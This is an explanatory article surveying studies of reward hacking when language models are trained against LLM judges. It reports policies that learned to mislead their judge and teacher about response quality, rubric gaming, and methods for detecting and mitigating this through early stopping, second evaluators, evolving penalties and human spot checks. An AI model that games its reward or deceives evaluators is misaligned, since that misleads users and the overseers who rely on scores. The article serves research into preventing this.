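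Giving the judge rubrics didn't stop the policies from learning to exploit it either. The teacher wrote specific criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge received them during its own training and when scoring the policies. The rubrics did contain useful information, since they had raised that model's agreement with the teacher from 41.7 to 60.9 before any judge training.

Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the teacher. The scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, and then much faster. Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, still got worse by the teacher's scores, though less severely than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

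### The teacher was deceived too

Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it no longer did what users asked. The policy had learned one general strategy for misleading an evaluator about the quality of its responses, and used it consistently across the about 100 outputs they inspected. The teacher rated these outputs highly despite the warning in its protocol. The team rewrote the protocol several times to target the strategy, but the teacher still didn't detect it.

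The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares responses instead of rating them. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that ignored its users' requests, scored 89.6% on the creative writing part. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, and Gemini 2.5, a leading model of 2025, scored 85.2%. The policy scored 39.1% on the part with hard technical prompts. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

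Training against a judge that compares responses was no safer than training against one that rates them. The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge to compare two responses, and it agreed with the teacher on 94.8% of pairs. A Llama policy trained against this judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, and its outputs again deceived the evaluator. The training took about six times as long as with ratings, because the judge had to compare the responses to each prompt with one another.

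The benchmark result shows that the deception carries over to a different model, task and set of prompts. But GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show whether an evaluator from an unrelated model family would have noticed it.

### What the teacher's reasoning contributed

The 4-billion-parameter judges give the clearest evidence on the value of distillation (training on the teacher's written reasoning). The judge trained with distillation reached an agreement of 85.9, and the one trained with GRPO alone reached 85.1. But policies trained against the GRPO-only judge failed when scored by the teacher, in the same way as policies trained against non-reasoning judges.

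The teacher's reasoning shows a judge what to examine, whereas GRPO rewards a judge only for its final score. Judges trained in these two ways probably differ most on the unusual outputs that a policy produces after hundreds of training steps, so a test set of ordinary responses can't distinguish them well.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. The team trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that the teacher had produced at low, medium and high effort. The judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens before scoring, and their agreement with the teacher was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. The low-effort judge led to the worst reward hacking and the high-effort judge to the highest scores from the teacher. (The medium-effort judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone have exactly the same published agreement, 85.99, which may be a copying error.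 The 4-billion-parameter comparison doesn't depend on it.)

A simple equation helps explain why a more faithful judge still led to useless responses. Let $s_J$ be the judge's score for a response, $s_T$ the teacher's, and $s_U$ the score a careful user would give. Then

$$s_J - s_U = (s_J - s_T) + (s_T - s_U)$$

The difference between a judge's score and the user's is the judge's error in copying the teacher plus the teacher's own error. Suppose a non-reasoning judge gives a worthless response a 9, while the teacher and the user both give it a 1. All eight points of error are the judge's, and comparing its scores with the teacher's reveals the problem. If a distilled judge and its teacher both give a worthless response a 9 and the user gives it a 1, all eight points are the teacher's. Distillation reduces only the copying error, so a policy that keeps being trained to raise its score ends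 up exploiting the teacher's weaknesses.

This also helps explain why the study's results differ from those of the creative writing experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, in which letter-only judges usually led to better policies than reasoning judges. The teacher in that experiment output only a letter, so the reasoning judges had no teacher reasoning to learn from. In both studies, the judges that worked most like the teacher produced the policies that the teacher rated highest.

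### How far the result reaches

In this synthetic setting, the teacher's judgments define what counts as good and no people scored the policies, so the study can't show how much the responses improved for users before deception became dominant. The study used only one teacher, and another might have different weaknesses or be harder for a small policy to deceive. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters, and the team describes its experiment with comparisons as initial.

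The results also provide little evidence about training with DPO on a dataset that a judge labels once, because the teacher's scores rose steeply only after at least 700 steps of trial and error.

### Does a stronger judge help?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two prompted judges, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, which checked responses to medical and science questions against rubrics. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses but was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%.

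Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint.

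The stronger judge therefore helped a lot, but it could only apply the rubric it had. Strong models preferred the trained policy's responses when they were shown the rubric, but preferred those from the model before training when they weren't. Training had made the responses more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A policy deceived gpt-oss-120b in the other study, but the judge held up well here. A list of specific criteria probably leaves less room for deception than a single overall score. The policy here may also have needed more training to learn to deceive the judge, since the HealthBench decline with the weak judge appeared at a step hundreds earlier than the one at which the deceptive strategy took over in the other study.

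### Stopping early

A developer can stop training when the responses stop improving, but the judge's own scores don't show when that happens. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, those scores peaked at or near the final checkpoint. The team proposes a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric $C$ in its prompt, and a program compares how likely the policy finds each response with and without that rubric:

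$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of response without the rubric as it would with it. When the gap stops closing, the policy has probably learned what it can from the rubric. In each run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A margin of 100 steps is useful but imprecise when the best checkpoint may come as early as step 200. The method also requires a rubric.

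Developers can instead monitor training with another evaluator. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the policy every 20 steps, while developers track how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that they can identify when hacking begins. They use this setup to explore an AI agent that looks for the onset in training logs.

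Tracking the teacher's scores would have caught the reward hacking with non-reasoning judges, because those scores fell, but not the deceptive policies, whose scores were still rising. The monitor has to be a person, or a model that doesn't share the judge's weaknesses.

### Updating the judge during training

If a policy's responses have moved away from those the judge learned from, the obvious remedy is to train the judge on the new responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses, and a large reward model labelled them in place of people. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and trained the policy against it.

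In the first round, the policy's true score, as given by the large model, collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance. Some reward hacking remained with every variant, and for most variants the gains faded after three rounds. The best results came from training the small model on data from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its SFT version each time. Policies that continued from a badly over-trained version were hard to correct.

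The team also combined the reward models from successive rounds. Averaging their scores was little better than using the latest model when the reward models were the smallest size, but it came close to the best method when they were about twice as large. At that larger size, taking the lowest score from any of them also came close. All the trained models had at most 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

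Retraining the judge once may achieve very little. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, retrained a reward model for counselling conversations on its original 30,000 samples plus about 15,000 pairs that showed the behaviour a policy had exploited. Its test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy found mostly different behaviour to exploit.

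Their own method, Dynalize, corrects the reward model's scores during training without changing the reward model itself. Every five steps, a large model reads 32 of the policy's recent responses, looks for habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model then checks every response against the active penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and in a second experiment almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

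*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a model revise the whole scoring system every five steps, including the criteria, how each one turns into points and how the points combine. It tests each proposed revision on recent responses and keeps the current version if none is better. The table compares both methods with training on an unchanged reward.

| Measure | Unchanged reward | Updated reward |
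|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues: counselling, late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Baldo and colleagues: creative writing, late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Li and colleagues: writing, responses with signs of hacking | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| Li and colleagues: writing quality | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Li and colleagues: role-play quality | 59.9 | 65.7 |

The improvement in role-play matters most, because the unchanged reward had left the policy slightly worse than before training (60.9). Li and colleagues also trained a policy with the final version of the scoring system from the start, and it scored only 60.6 in role-play, so the benefit came from changing the system as the policy changed. Other models supplied all these quality scores. In the counselling experiment, the model that wrote the penalties also graded the results, which may have inflated the method's scores. Scores from a second grader,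 Kimi-K3, confirmed that training without penalties ended in a decline.

Updating a judge requires correct labels for the new responses. In Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's experiment, the labels were correct by definition, because the model that supplied them also defined what counted as correct. If gpt-oss-120b had relabelled the deceptive outputs, it would have scored them highly again, and each update would have taught the judge to reward them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may end up with a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

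Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts, updating the rubrics, and training judges on deceptive outputs, but they tested none of these against their own deceptive policies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead has two copies of a policy argue before a weaker judge that never changes.

### Checks by people

None of these studies measured how much regular human checks during training would help, but arithmetic suggests they are worth doing. If a share $h$ of the responses shows an obvious fault, a person who reads $n$ of them finds at least one with probability $1 - (1-h)^n$. In the earlier example of an overrated feature, someone reading 50 responses would have a 43% chance of catching it at step 50 and an over 99% chance at step 100. In the gpt-oss-120b study, deceptive outputs were so common by the end that reading a handful would have been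 enough to find one.

Gradual losses of accuracy or relevance are harder to notice, and a small sample can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt the developers adjusted until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 code repositories. On the full set of 54, it agreed 51.9% of the time. People who check a policy therefore need fresh responses each time, separate from any they used to adjust the judge.

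Checks are easiest to add when training alternates between writing responses and learning from them. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a policy that wrote new responses only every 100 steps did as well as one that wrote them at every step. If the same holds for chat, a developer could pause after each batch, have someone read a sample and compare it with one from the previous batch, and discard the new batch if the judge has started to reward the wrong thing.
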